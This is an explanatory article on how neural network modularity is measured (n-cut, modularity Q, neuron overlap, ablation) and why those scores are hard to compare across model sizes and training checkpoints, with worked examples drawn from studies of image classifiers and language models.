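# How neural network modularity changes with model scale and training time

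## What does it mean for a neural network to be modular?

A neural network is modular to the extent that its parts are separable. They may be separable in structure, with groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. They may also be separable in function, so that damaging one part harms one ability and spares the others. Researchers have looked for modules in networks ranging from fifty neurons to language models with more than a hundred billion parameters, but they know much less about whether modularity rises or falls with network size or during training.

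### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes on to the next layer. A neuron can raise another's activation through a positive weight or lower it through a negative one. The weights, along with some added constants, are the network's parameters, and a model's size or scale usually means how many parameters it has.

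Training begins with random weights. Each training step runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error and changes every weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. In *Pre-carved Niches*, for example, Li and Li (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small language model with 410 million parameters and 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Each step used about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and they saved a checkpoint after every step.

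### Structure and function

Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's neurons form groups with dense or strong connections within them and sparse or weak connections between them. Researchers can measure it from the weights alone, without running the network. Functional modularity is the degree to which different abilities depend on different parts of the network, so that an experimenter can damage one ability without damaging the others. Measuring it requires running the network on a set of tasks and interfering with it during those runs.

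Modular wiring does not guarantee that the modules specialize in different functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) trained networks made of two halves, each with 25 neurons, and varied the number of connections between them. Each half received a picture of one handwritten digit, and the network had to name one digit or the other depending on whether the two had the same parity. Each half could therefore recognize its own digit and needed only one bit from the other half. Even in networks that counted as very modular by their wiring, the halves were only weakly specialized, and specialization rose sharply only when almost no cross connections remained. In an earlier version with 100 neurons in each half, described in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) found that two of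 their three measures of specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible cross connections remained. They suggest that the task may explain part of this, since very few connections are enough to carry one bit. A task that required more communication between the halves might give different results.

Two sets of neurons can also serve different abilities despite strong connections between them, because which neurons are active depends on the input, and the weights alone do not show which connections carry a signal during a given task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons that matter most for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with little overlap between the four sets. It did not measure how strongly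 the sets are connected. A module can even be a subspace, meaning directions in the space of activations to which many neurons contribute at once. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) looks for modules of this kind.

Functional measures can also disagree with each other. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped the neurons of small networks first by how they respond to inputs and then by how they affect the output. The two methods mostly grouped different neurons together. A claim that a network is "modular" therefore means little unless we know which measure it is based on.

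### Scoring the wiring: n-cut and Q

Both structural scores start from a graph. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats each neuron as a node and each connection as an edge, weighted by the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a strong inhibiting link counts as much as a strong exciting one. The edges have no direction, although signals in these networks run one way. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) reports that most researchers make this simplification to keep the problem tractable.

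The normalized cut, or n-cut, scores a division of the graph into groups X₁, …, Xₖ:

n-cut = Σ (weight leaving group Xᵢ) / (total weight of group Xᵢ)

A group's total weight is the sum of its neurons' edge weights, so an edge between two neurons in the group counts twice. A network with a low n-cut is more clusterable, meaning it divides well into groups.

The modularity score Q, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced for networks in general, compares the weight inside the groups with what chance would put there:

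Q = Σ [ Lᵢ/M − (dᵢ/2M)² ]

Here M is the total weight of all edges, Lᵢ is the weight of the edges inside group i, and dᵢ is the group's total weight, as in the n-cut. The squared term is the share of edge weight expected inside the group if edges were placed at random while each node kept its total weight. Q is zero when the division is no better than chance. In the social and similar networks that Newman and Girvan studied, Q was usually between about 0.3 and 0.7 when the communities were clear.

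A network of eight neurons shows how the two scores behave. It has two layers of four neurons, with all sixteen possible connections between the layers. Group A contains the first two neurons of each layer, and group B contains the other two. Four connections are within A, four are within B, and eight run between the groups.

Suppose first that every connection inside a group has weight 0.9 and every connection between groups has weight 0.1. Each neuron has two connections of each kind, so its weights sum to 2.0, and the sum over each group's neurons is 8.0. Eight connections leave each group, with a total weight of 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, so n-cut = 0.8/8 + 0.8/8 = 0.2. The whole graph has weight M = 8, and the four connections inside each group have a total weight of 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so Q = 2 × [3.6/8 − (8/16)²] = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4.

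If the inside connections are instead 0.6 and the cross connections 0.4, the groups become less distinct. Each neuron's connections still total 2.0, but the weight leaving each group is now 3.2. The n-cut rises to 3.2/8 + 3.2/8 = 0.8, and Q falls to 2 × (2.4/8 − 0.25) = 0.1.

| | Clear groups | Blurred groups | No groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each inside connection | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each cross connection | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
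| Total weight between A and B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| n-cut | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

For two groups, the n-cut equals the probability that a random walker in group A leaves it in one step, plus the same probability for group B (von Luxburg, 2007, *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*). In the clear graph, a walker on either side crosses with probability 0.1, so the n-cut is 0.2. For k groups, Filan and colleagues divide the n-cut by k and interpret the result as roughly the share of a group's edge weight that crosses its boundary.

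The blurred graph also shows why the formula divides by the group totals. Minimizing the cut weight alone would favor splitting off a single neuron, which cuts 2.0 instead of 3.2 but reveals nothing about the network. The n-cut of that split is 2/2 + 2/14, or about 1.14, which is worse than the even split's 0.8.

For two groups of equal total weight, as here, n-cut and Q give the same information, but they can rank divisions differently when the groups are uneven. The clear graph has a Q of 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups. Béna and Goodman still saw only weak specialization in two-part networks that scored above 0.4.

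In a real network nobody knows the groups in advance, and finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too hard to do exactly. Researchers use spectral clustering, an approximate method that isn't guaranteed to find a division close to the best one. A published n-cut is therefore the score of the division the algorithm found. Researchers also choose the number of groups, and Filan and colleagues used twelve in their main experiments.

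### Scoring the abilities: overlap and ablation

Measuring task-neuron overlap starts with listing the neurons that matter most for each task. Han and colleagues built their lists with attribution patching, which uses pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". For each neuron, they multiplied the difference between its activations on the two versions by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would shift the model's output toward one answer or the other. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two versions and influences the answer. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

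The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the length of one list. If two lists of 1,000 neurons have 200 in common, the overlap is 20%. Han and colleagues instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number of distinct neurons across both lists. In this example it is 200/1,800, or 11%. For lists of equal length, an overlap of s corresponds to a Jaccard index of s/(2 − s), which is about half of s when s is small.

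The length of the lists also affects how much overlap to expect by chance. Li and Li kept the top 1%, and two random lists of that length would share 1% of their members on average. They considered this baseline too low, because many tasks use some of the same early-layer neurons regardless of content. They instead used 4.2%, the average overlap they measured between certain related tasks after the first training step.

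A high attribution score only estimates the effect of interfering with a neuron. Ablation tests that estimate by disabling a chosen part of the network and measuring which abilities suffer. The simplest method is to set the activations to zero. Han and colleagues object that zero may lie outside a neuron's normal range, so performance could drop for reasons unrelated to the neuron's role. They instead replaced each activation with the neuron's activation on the altered version of the problem, although zeroing gave similar results. When they disabled the top neurons for one task, accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% for tasks in other domains. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) reports similarly selective damage in three open models when the top 0.5% of neurons for a task were suppressed.

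If disabling part A of a network ruins arithmetic but spares grammar, that is weak evidence of modularity, because arithmetic may be the more fragile skill and damage anywhere might have had the same effect. A double dissociation, in which disabling part A harms only arithmetic and disabling part B harms only grammar, is stronger evidence. In practice "only" means "much more", and the amount of harm to the other ability that researchers accept varies between studies.

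### Baseline networks

Any uneven set of weights allows some division that looks better than none. If we randomly shuffle the sixteen weights of the clear graph above, eight strong and eight weak, about half of the strong ones will run between A and B, and the n-cut of that division will be close to 1. But a clustering algorithm can choose new groups, and it will often find a division of the shuffled graph that scores well by chance.

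For this reason, Filan and colleagues compare each trained network with copies that have the same weights in each layer, but shuffled. Absolute clusterability is the trained network's n-cut. Relative clusterability is how many standard deviations that n-cut lies below the n-cuts of the shuffled copies.

A network's n-cut can improve while its advantage over its shuffled copies grows only slightly or even disappears. In one experiment, Filan and colleagues trained ten small networks on shrunken images of digits and then pruned them, which means removing most of the weakest weights. The average n-cut fell from 10.02 to 7.11, but the average for the shuffled copies also fell, from 10.04 to 7.43. Most of the apparent gain in modularity therefore came from having fewer connections, and only a little came from how the remaining ones were arranged. In another ten networks, they added a penalty during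 training that rewards clusterable weights. Before pruning, these networks averaged 8.93, which was better than the ordinary networks' 10.02 but worse than the 8.14 of their own shuffled copies.

Someone who wants to take a network apart can use a low n-cut whatever its cause, but testing whether learning arranges the weights into groups requires comparing the network's n-cut with those of shuffled copies. The formula for Q already includes a baseline, but *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) warns that a network's best Q is meaningful only when compared with the best Q of a random graph of the same size. This was an early sign that raw scores from small and large networks can't be compared directly.

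### Why the trend matters

Modules are of practical interest because they could help people understand what networks do. Filan and colleagues point out that people can inspect a modular system one part at a time and then combine what they learn. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, add that going neuron by neuron scales poorly, because large models have so many neurons and a single one seldom means much. They trained small game-playing networks with a penalty on long connections and found separate modules for movement along different axes, whose roles they could check by editing the weights. How well studying networks by module works on the largest models, where it is needed most, would therefore depend on whether modularity rises or falls with size.

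The remaining questions are whether modularity increases or decreases as models gain parameters, and as a single model trains. The second is easier to study because checkpoints from one training run share the same size and design, though the network's abilities change during training. Comparisons between sizes are harder to interpret because developers usually train larger models on more data as well, and the larger models can do more.

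Han and colleagues studied six main models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, and in all of them tasks from the same domain shared far more neurons than tasks from different domains. In GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, they found only a broad division between language and everything else. The difference could be due to size, but GPT-2 also performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues attribute the missing structure to that failure, since attribution patching can hardly locate the neurons behind an ability that the model does not have.

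## Why are scores from small and large networks hard to compare?

If every pair of nodes in a random graph has a 1% chance of a connection, an algorithm that searches for the best Q would find about 0.31 in a graph of 1,000 nodes and about 0.10 in a graph of 10,000 nodes. The smaller graph scores higher even though neither was built with modules. The n-cut and the functional measures also vary with a network's size and design, not just its modularity, which can make either the smaller or the larger network look more modular than it is.

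### Chance alone produces a positive Q

The formula for Q subtracts the weight expected inside each group by chance, so a division chosen without regard to the connections scores about zero. Clustering algorithms, however, try many divisions and keep the best one, and even a random graph has some divisions with more connections inside the groups than expected. Reichardt and Bornholdt (2006) derived an approximation for the best Q in a random graph of N nodes, where each pair has a connection with probability p:

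Q ≈ 0.97 × √[(1 − p)/(pN)]

The product pN is roughly the number of connections per node. A graph with 1,000 nodes and p = 0.01 has pN = 10, so Q ≈ 0.97 × √(0.99/10) = 0.31. A graph with 10,000 nodes and the same density has pN = 100, so Q ≈ 0.97 × √(0.99/100) = 0.10. If the larger graph had only 10 connections per node, its Q would also be 0.31.

In a fully connected network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the neighboring layers, so widening the layers adds connections per neuron and lowers the Q expected by chance. Pruning 90% of the connections raises that chance level at least threefold. The formula assumes a graph without layers or weights, so it is only a rough guide for neural networks.

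Q can also rise with size. Botta and del Genio (2016), in *Finding network communities using modularity density*, consider a graph of κ groups that have equal numbers of links and no links to each other. Its Q is 1 − 1/κ, however dense the groups are. Ten such groups score 0.90 and a hundred score 0.99, so a graph with more copies of the same part scores higher. *Quality functions in community detection* warns against comparing the Q of networks of very different sizes because the best Q usually grows with size.

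Q can be high even in networks where most people would see no modules. A tree is a connected graph without loops, and no part of it is more densely connected than any other part of the same size. In *Communities and bottlenecks*, Bagrow (2012) calculated a Q of about 0.7 for a tree with 53 nodes and 0.91 for one with 12,222 nodes and more branches at each fork. Most of the divisions Bagrow examined in trees also passed tests of statistical significance, so comparing the trees with random graphs would not have exposed the problem.

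The n-cut changes with size too. Bagrow makes this point with a closely related score, using a square grid whose edges wrap around so that every node has four neighbors and every region looks the same. Splitting a 10 × 10 grid in half cuts 20 of its 200 links, which gives an n-cut of 0.2, as low as that of the eight-neuron graph with clear groups. Splitting a 100 × 100 grid in half cuts 200 of its 20,000 links, which gives an n-cut of 0.02. The n-cut falls as the grid grows because the number of links inside each half grows faster than the number of links between the halves.

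### Maximizing Q can merge obvious modules

Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in 2007 that maximizing Q can miss small modules in a large graph, a problem known as the resolution limit. *Quality functions in community detection* illustrates it with a ring of cliques, which are groups where every node has a link to every other node. Each clique has five nodes and ten internal links, and a single link joins it to the next clique. The obvious division treats each clique as a module.

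For n cliques of m nodes each, the scores of two possible divisions are:

Q (one clique per group) = 1 − 2/[m(m − 1) + 2] − 1/n

Q (two cliques per group) = 1 − 1/[m(m − 1) + 2] − 2/n

In a ring of n cliques with m nodes each, where single edges join neighboring cliques, grouping the cliques in pairs gives a higher modularity score (Q) than treating each clique as a module once n exceeds m(m − 1) + 2. This threshold is 22 for five-node cliques. With 30 of these cliques, separate modules score 0.876 and pairs score 0.888, so an algorithm that maximizes Q would report 15 modules instead of 30. In a ring of 120 five-node cliques, groups of three score best.

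| | 12 cliques | 30 cliques | 120 cliques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q with one clique per group | 0.826 | 0.876 | 0.901 |
| Q with two cliques per group | 0.788 | 0.888 | 0.938 |
| Q with three cliques per group | 0.720 | 0.870 | 0.945 |
| Modules found by maximizing Q | 12 | 15 | 40 |
| Lowest n-cut with 12 groups | 1.09 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The chance term in the formula causes this. The expected number of links between two groups is the product of their total degrees divided by twice the number of links in the whole graph. Each clique has a total degree of 22. The ring of 12 has 132 links, so the expected number between two neighboring cliques is 22 × 22/264 = 1.8. They have only one, so Q is higher if they stay separate. In the ring of 30, the cliques and the link between them are the same, but the expected number falls to 22 × 22/660 = 0.7. One link is now more than expected, so merging the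 cliques raises Q.

With the n-cut, fixing the number of groups in advance prevents this kind of merging, but the score still changes for a different reason. With 12 groups, each group is one clique in the smallest ring and ten cliques in the largest. Either way, a group has two outgoing links, but the larger group has ten times the total weight, so the n-cut is a tenth as high. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups for networks of very different sizes.

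How much this matters for neural networks depends on whether larger networks have more modules or bigger ones, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Neural networks may also have modules at several levels. Fortunato (2009) notes in *Community detection in graphs* that communities in real networks usually contain smaller communities, and that a single division can describe only one of those levels.

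### Untrained networks already have different scores

Filan and colleagues also measured n-cuts before training, again with 12 groups. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image, had n-cuts between 10.90 and 10.95. VGG, a much deeper convolutional network, had n-cuts between 8.45 and 8.63, so it looked the most clusterable of the three even before training. In the convolutional graphs, each node is a channel, which is the output of one filter across the whole image.

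Depth probably explains much of the difference. In a simplified network with equal weights and only two or three layers of equal size, the best 12 groups each take a twelfth of every layer. One twelfth of a neuron's connection weight then stays inside its group and eleven twelfths leave, so the n-cut is 12 × 11/12 = 11. The small convolutional networks, which have three convolutional layers, have scores close to this.

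With 12 layers, the groups can follow the order of the layers instead. The layers form six pairs of neighbors, and splitting each pair in half gives 12 groups. In the four middle pairs, three quarters of each group's weight leaves the group. In the first and last pairs, which have a neighboring pair on only one side, two thirds leaves. The n-cut is 8 × 3/4 + 4 × 2/3 = 8.67, close to the scores of untrained VGG with its 13 convolutional layers. This grouping has nothing to do with learning, so if larger models are also deeper, their n-cuts can fall because of depth alone.

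Other design choices can have similar effects. Filan and colleagues attribute the low n-cut of Inception-V3, an image network with parallel branches, to its modular architecture. The n-cuts of untrained VGG and the small convolutional networks differ by more than two points. Training without pruning or weight penalties changed the n-cut of Filan and colleagues' fully connected networks by much less, only a few tenths.

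### Results depend on the search for groups

Whether a network counts as clusterable can depend on the number of groups. Filan and colleagues repeated their test with fewer than 12 groups and compared each trained network with 320 shuffled copies. The table shows their results for pruned networks trained on handwritten digits without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training.

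| Number of groups | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 10 of 10 |

With two groups, the division with the lowest n-cut may fall between two layers. Shuffling moves weights within a layer without changing their total, so this division has the same n-cut in the trained network and in its shuffled copies. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups does not put the rows on a common scale either, since it gives 0.17, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.71.

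Good divisions are also harder to find in large networks. Spectral clustering ends with a step called k-means, which starts from random positions and can settle on a poor division. Filan and colleagues found the results less stable for large image networks and used 100 random starts instead of the usual 10. Without the extra starts, the algorithm may miss good divisions more often in large networks, making those networks look less clusterable than they are.

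Algorithms developed for other kinds of graph can also fail on neural networks. Soligo and colleagues started from the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups as long as this raises Q. In their game-playing networks, the inputs connected to so many neurons that the standard algorithm often split a module between layers. They added a stage that merges groups when this makes them more isolated or brings them closer to the groups found from the neurons' activity. The added stage raised the modules' average isolation, the share of connection weight that stays inside them, by 16.8% without changing the networks.

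The random seed alone can shift the score. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) built a graph of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 model. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. They do not connect directly. Instead, each head adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream, which later heads read. Wang used the weights to calculate how well the directions one head writes in match those a later head reads from, and linked the two heads if the match was exceptionally strong for heads that many layers apart. The largest connected part of the graph had 133 heads and 717 links.

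Wang ran the Louvain algorithm on this graph with ten seeds. Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285, and nine runs found five groups while one found six. Wang compared the first division with the other nine using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The index averaged 0.84 and fell as low as 0.67. Two models' Q values could therefore differ by 0.02 because of the seed, even if the algorithm found broadly similar groups each time.

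Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives a best Q of about 0.28 for a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 links. Most of GPT-2's scores are no higher than that. The comparison is rough because the links in Wang's graph have weights from one to three and some heads have many more links than others. Still, a Q of 0.28 is not evidence of modules in a graph of this size.

Wang's ablation provides stronger evidence. One group of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had identified from their behavior as copying text from earlier in the prompt. Freezing the whole group's output removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy a repeated sequence, while freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. The group is clearly important for this ability, but we could not have learned that from the overall Q.

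This control is harder to construct in some larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the corresponding group had 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Random sets with the same number of heads per layer therefore had to overlap with the group, and they shared 222 heads with it. Freezing these random sets destroyed 90.5% of the copying ability, compared with 97.1% for the group itself. The damage fell to 2.9% only when Wang drew equally large sets from outside the group, regardless of layer, but these sets no longer control for which layers the heads are in.

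### Large networks can turn tiny differences into huge z-scores

Comparing a network with its shuffled copies removes some of the effects of size, but converting the difference to a z-score adds another. The n-cut sums over many connections, so chance differences between them tend to average out. If one network has 100 times as many independent connections as another, the standard deviation of its shuffled scores should be about a tenth as large. The same difference in n-cut then gives a z-score about ten times as high.

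Among Filan and colleagues' image networks, ResNet-18's n-cut was 7% below the average of its shuffled copies, or about 2 standard deviations. The larger ResNet-50's was only 1.4% below, but this was about 60 standard deviations because its shuffled copies varied much less. The figure of 60 is rough, since the published standard deviation is rounded to 0.001. The spread among shuffled copies doesn't always shrink with network size, and was wider for VGG-19 than for VGG-16. P-values don't solve the problem, because with 100 shuffled copies the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01, and every network with a lower n-cut than all its copies gets that same value.

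Wang's measurements of individual neurons show how much the choice of unit can matter. Wang compared the direction one neuron writes to with the direction another reads from, using the cosine of the angle between them and ignoring its sign. In a residual stream with d dimensions, a random pair typically has a cosine of about 1/√d. Wang counted pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5. This threshold is 14 times the typical chance value in GPT-2, where d is 768, and 32 times in Pythia-6.9B, where d is 4,096. GPT-2 had 2,066 such pairs and Pythia-6.9B had 1,837. The counts are similar, but as a share of all possible pairs, the larger model's was about 240 times smaller, and each of its pairs was further from chance.

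Z-scores can also depend on which period of training is used as the baseline. Li and Li found that the overlap between two grammar tasks jumped by 0.154 from one training step to the next. That jump was 20.4 standard deviations relative to the variation over the first 17 steps, but 6.2 relative to the variation over the full run.

### Overlap depends on how many neurons researchers count

Functional measures require a rule for deciding which neurons matter to a task, but not a graph. Li and Li kept the top 1% of neurons and Han and colleagues the top 0.1%, so the overlap expected by chance is ten times as high in Li and Li's study.

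Li and Li also report the one-sided overlap, while Han and colleagues report the Jaccard index, which is about half as large when the overlap is small. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard index of J corresponds to a one-sided overlap of 2J/(1 + J).

At the first training step, Li and Li's most similar pair of tasks had a one-sided overlap of 0.140, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of only about 0.075. Han and colleagues report an average Jaccard index of 0.129 for tasks in the same domain. Even after conversion, the values are not directly comparable because the two studies' lists cover different shares of the neurons.

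Model size affects the measured overlap between tasks even when the same percentage of neurons is compared in every model. Suppose two tasks depend on 500 neurons each and share 100 of them, both in a model with 50,000 neurons and in one with 500,000. In the smaller model, the top 1% for each task is 500 neurons, so the overlap is 100/500, or 20%. In the larger model, the top 1% is 5,000 neurons, 4,500 of which hardly matter to the task. If those are effectively random, the two lists share about 150 neurons, and the overlap falls to 3%. The tasks would look more separate in the larger model although they share exactly as many of the neurons they depend on. A list of fixed length would be too short for larger models if they used more neurons for each task.

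Scores also depend on how neurons are ranked. Li and Li ranked neurons once by how strongly they favored the correct answer and once by the size of their effect in either direction. Even for the same task at the same checkpoint, the two lists had a Jaccard index of at most 0.28, so they do not combine results from the two rankings.

### Equal training can mean several things

Comparing networks of different sizes also requires choosing which checkpoints to match. All the Pythia models were trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens, so matching checkpoints by step also matches them by tokens. But the number of tokens per parameter still differs, and by the end of training it was about 1,900 for Pythia-160M and about 107 for Pythia-2.8B.

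In Wang's data, the gap between two model sizes can depend heavily on the checkpoint. One of Wang's measures is the share of attention-head pairs that match much less well than expected by chance, for the connections that determine what content the later head passes on. At step 4,000, this share was 45% in Pythia-160M and 9% in Pythia-2.8B, but by the end of training it was 63% and 50%. Most of the early gap arose because the larger model developed this structure later.

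Researchers could compare models at the same loss, a measure of their error in predicting text. Larger models usually reach a given loss in fewer steps, so this compares a large model early in training with a small one later. If modular structure takes many steps to develop, the large model would look less modular because it had trained for fewer steps. Comparing fully trained models avoids this problem, but the larger model will usually have more abilities, and any difference in modularity could come from those abilities instead of size.

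### What a fair comparison needs

The best starting point is a single family of models with the same design, training data and order of training examples. This rules out differences as large as those between untrained VGG and the small convolutional networks. But members of a family still differ in width and usually in depth, both of which affect the scores. Ideally, researchers would vary width and depth separately and train several copies of each size, because they cannot tell from a single pair of models how much of a difference comes from the random starting weights. Even a clear trend in one family may not hold in another.

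Each model also needs more than one baseline. An untrained copy shows what score the architecture produces, and a copy with shuffled weights shows what score the distribution of weights in each layer produces. In pruned networks, Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the remaining weights, which keeps the pattern of connections intact. The baselines can give different results. For example, penalties on the weights during training can make the shuffled copies far more clusterable than the trained network. None of the baselines shows whether the groups are modules in a useful sense. Lange and colleagues, who used 500 untrained networks as a reference, doubt that Q's baseline of random connections is right for neurons with similar functions.

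Researchers should report the raw score, the average and spread of each baseline, the difference as a percentage of the baseline, and the z-score. A reader could then see that ResNet-50's difference was small but very consistent. Percentages aren't fully comparable either, because the lowest possible n-cut depends on the architecture and the number of groups. Repeating the analysis with different numbers of groups and different seeds shows whether a trend depends on those choices, but it cannot show which number of groups is correct. Researchers can check overlap between tasks in a similar way, by repeating the analysis with lists of neurons of several lengths, set both as a percentage of all neurons and as a fixed number.

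Modularity density, a score that also takes into account how many of the possible links inside each group exist, might remove some of these problems. Botta and del Genio argue that it avoids the resolution limit and allows direct comparisons between networks of different sizes. In a layered neural network, however, neurons link only to neurons in adjacent layers. A group that spans two layers of equal size can therefore have at most about half of all possible links, and one that spans 12 such layers at most about 15%. Without a correction, the score would penalize modules that run through many layers.

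For functional measures, the models should also perform about equally well on the tasks. Otherwise, a difference in ability can be mistaken for an effect of size. GPT-2, for example, lacked separate reasoning neurons, but it also could not do the reasoning tasks. Matching performance usually means stopping the larger model earlier, so the models differ in training time. Researchers can measure each model at several checkpoints and compare the curves twice, once by training step and once by performance. If the larger model is more modular in both comparisons, neither training time nor performance alone is likely to explain the difference. If the comparisons disagree, researchers cannot separate the effect of size from that of training using these data.

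## Does training itself make the weights more clusterable?

In small image classifiers, training usually makes the weights somewhat more clusterable, provided the network learns to fit its data. Extra training steps alone seem to have no effect. Most of the evidence comes from Filan and colleagues, who first reported the effect for fully connected networks in 2020 and replaced that report in 2021 with a broader study that also covers convolutional networks.

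### How the test works

Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide each network's weight graph into 12 groups and calculated the n-cut. They then repeated both steps on 50 shuffled copies.

Spectral clustering gives every neuron a number, chosen so that strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. If xᵢ is the number for neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between neurons i and j, and dᵢ is the total weight of neuron i's edges, the algorithm minimizes

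Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ dᵢxᵢ²

where the top sum runs over all edges and the bottom sum over all neurons. A further condition, Σ dᵢxᵢ = 0, rules out giving every neuron the same number. The lowest possible value is an eigenvalue of a matrix called the normalized graph Laplacian.

In the eight-neuron graph with clear groups, the best solution is +1 for every neuron in group A and −1 for every neuron in group B. Only the eight connections between the groups then add to the top sum. Each adds 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, for a total of 3.2. The bottom sum is 8 × 2.0 = 16, so the ratio is 0.2, which equals the n-cut of that division. Real networks rarely give such neat numbers, so for 12 groups the algorithm gives each neuron 12 coordinates and uses k-means to group neurons whose coordinates are close together.

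A network that is more clusterable than all 50 of its copies has a p-value of 1/51, or just under 0.02. Among dozens of networks, one or two could reach that value by luck. The evidence is much stronger when ten out of ten networks trained in the same way are more clusterable than all their copies.

### Pruning and dropout

The main networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They started with n-cuts of about 10.3, and ordinary training changed this by only a few tenths. The change was much larger after pruning, especially in networks trained with dropout. Pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 8.350, compared with 9.247 for their shuffled copies.

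The n-cut of these networks fell by about 1.95 from its starting level. Shuffled copies, with the same weights in random positions, had an n-cut about 1.05 below that level. Slightly more than half of the improvement therefore came from the values of the weights, mainly because pruning had removed most of the weights. The rest came from how the remaining weights were arranged.

Few connections do not guarantee a low n-cut. Graphs called expanders have very few edges per node and still resist division into groups.

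Even the most clusterable of these networks is far from splitting cleanly into separate modules. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the approximate share of a group's connection weight that goes to other groups. The table includes the ten-group result for MNIST networks without dropout and a network that memorized random images.

| Pruned networks | Groups | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Difference | Weight leaving a group, trained | Weight leaving a group, shuffled |
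|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with dropout | 12 | 8.350 | 9.247 | 9.7% | 70% | 77% |
| MNIST, without dropout | 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 3.5% | 71% | 74% |
| Memorized random images, without dropout | 12 | 8.746 | 9.154 | 4.5% | 73% | 76% |

It is unclear why dropout helps. It adds noise by switching off random neurons, and another kind of noise may have a similar effect. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks trained with a penalty based on Poisson noise, which grows with signal strength. The weights became more modular as the penalty's strength increased from 0 to 2. The paper uses a different measure of modularity, which groups neurons in the same layer by the similarity of their inputs and counts the groups using the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. For a network with four inputs, four eigenvalues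 near 0 and the rest near 1 would indicate four modules.

### More training without learning

A network that trains for longer usually learns more, so the MNIST results alone cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of taking many training steps. To separate them, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. These images contain no pattern that would help with new examples, so a network can only succeed by memorizing them.

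The first random dataset was too large for the networks to learn. Their n-cut was still at its initial level after 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and after 1,000.

The second dataset was small enough to memorize. Networks trained on it without dropout had an average n-cut of 10.093 before pruning, slightly below the starting level. After pruning, the average was 8.746, compared with 9.154 for the shuffled copies, and all ten networks were significantly more clusterable than their copies. The ten networks were about as clusterable as networks trained on real digits.

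Repeated weight updates alone did not produce clusters in the networks trained for 1,000 epochs. Clusters appeared only when the network could fit its data. This may be because updates from different examples largely cancel out when a network can't fit them, leaving little lasting structure in the weights. The experiment did not test this explanation.

However, memorizing random images was enough to make the weights more clusterable. These images have no objects, strokes or subtasks for different modules to handle, so clusterability doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned separate parts of its task. The comparison also doesn't show whether the n-cut keeps falling after a network has fitted its data, because it only includes networks at the end of training.

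### Weight penalties change the comparison

Many developers add a penalty on large weights during training. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to push many weights to almost zero. An L2 penalty uses the squares of the weights, so it shrinks large weights strongly but small ones only slightly. With either penalty, Filan and colleagues often found that the shuffled copies were more clusterable than the trained network.

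This need not mean that the trained network is hard to divide. Suppose two layers of four neurons have four connections of weight 1 and twelve of weight 0.01. If training has put all four strong connections between the same two neurons in each layer, the best division into two groups separates those four neurons from the other four, with an n-cut of 0.51. If the strong connections instead join four separate pairs of neurons, the best division puts two pairs in each group, with an n-cut of 0.04. Only about 2% of shuffles would put the strong connections back into a two-by-two block, so most shuffled copies spread them over more neurons, and many are easier to divide. Weight penalties could have this effect if they concentrate the strong connections on a few neurons, but Filan and colleagues' scores alone are not enough to confirm that.

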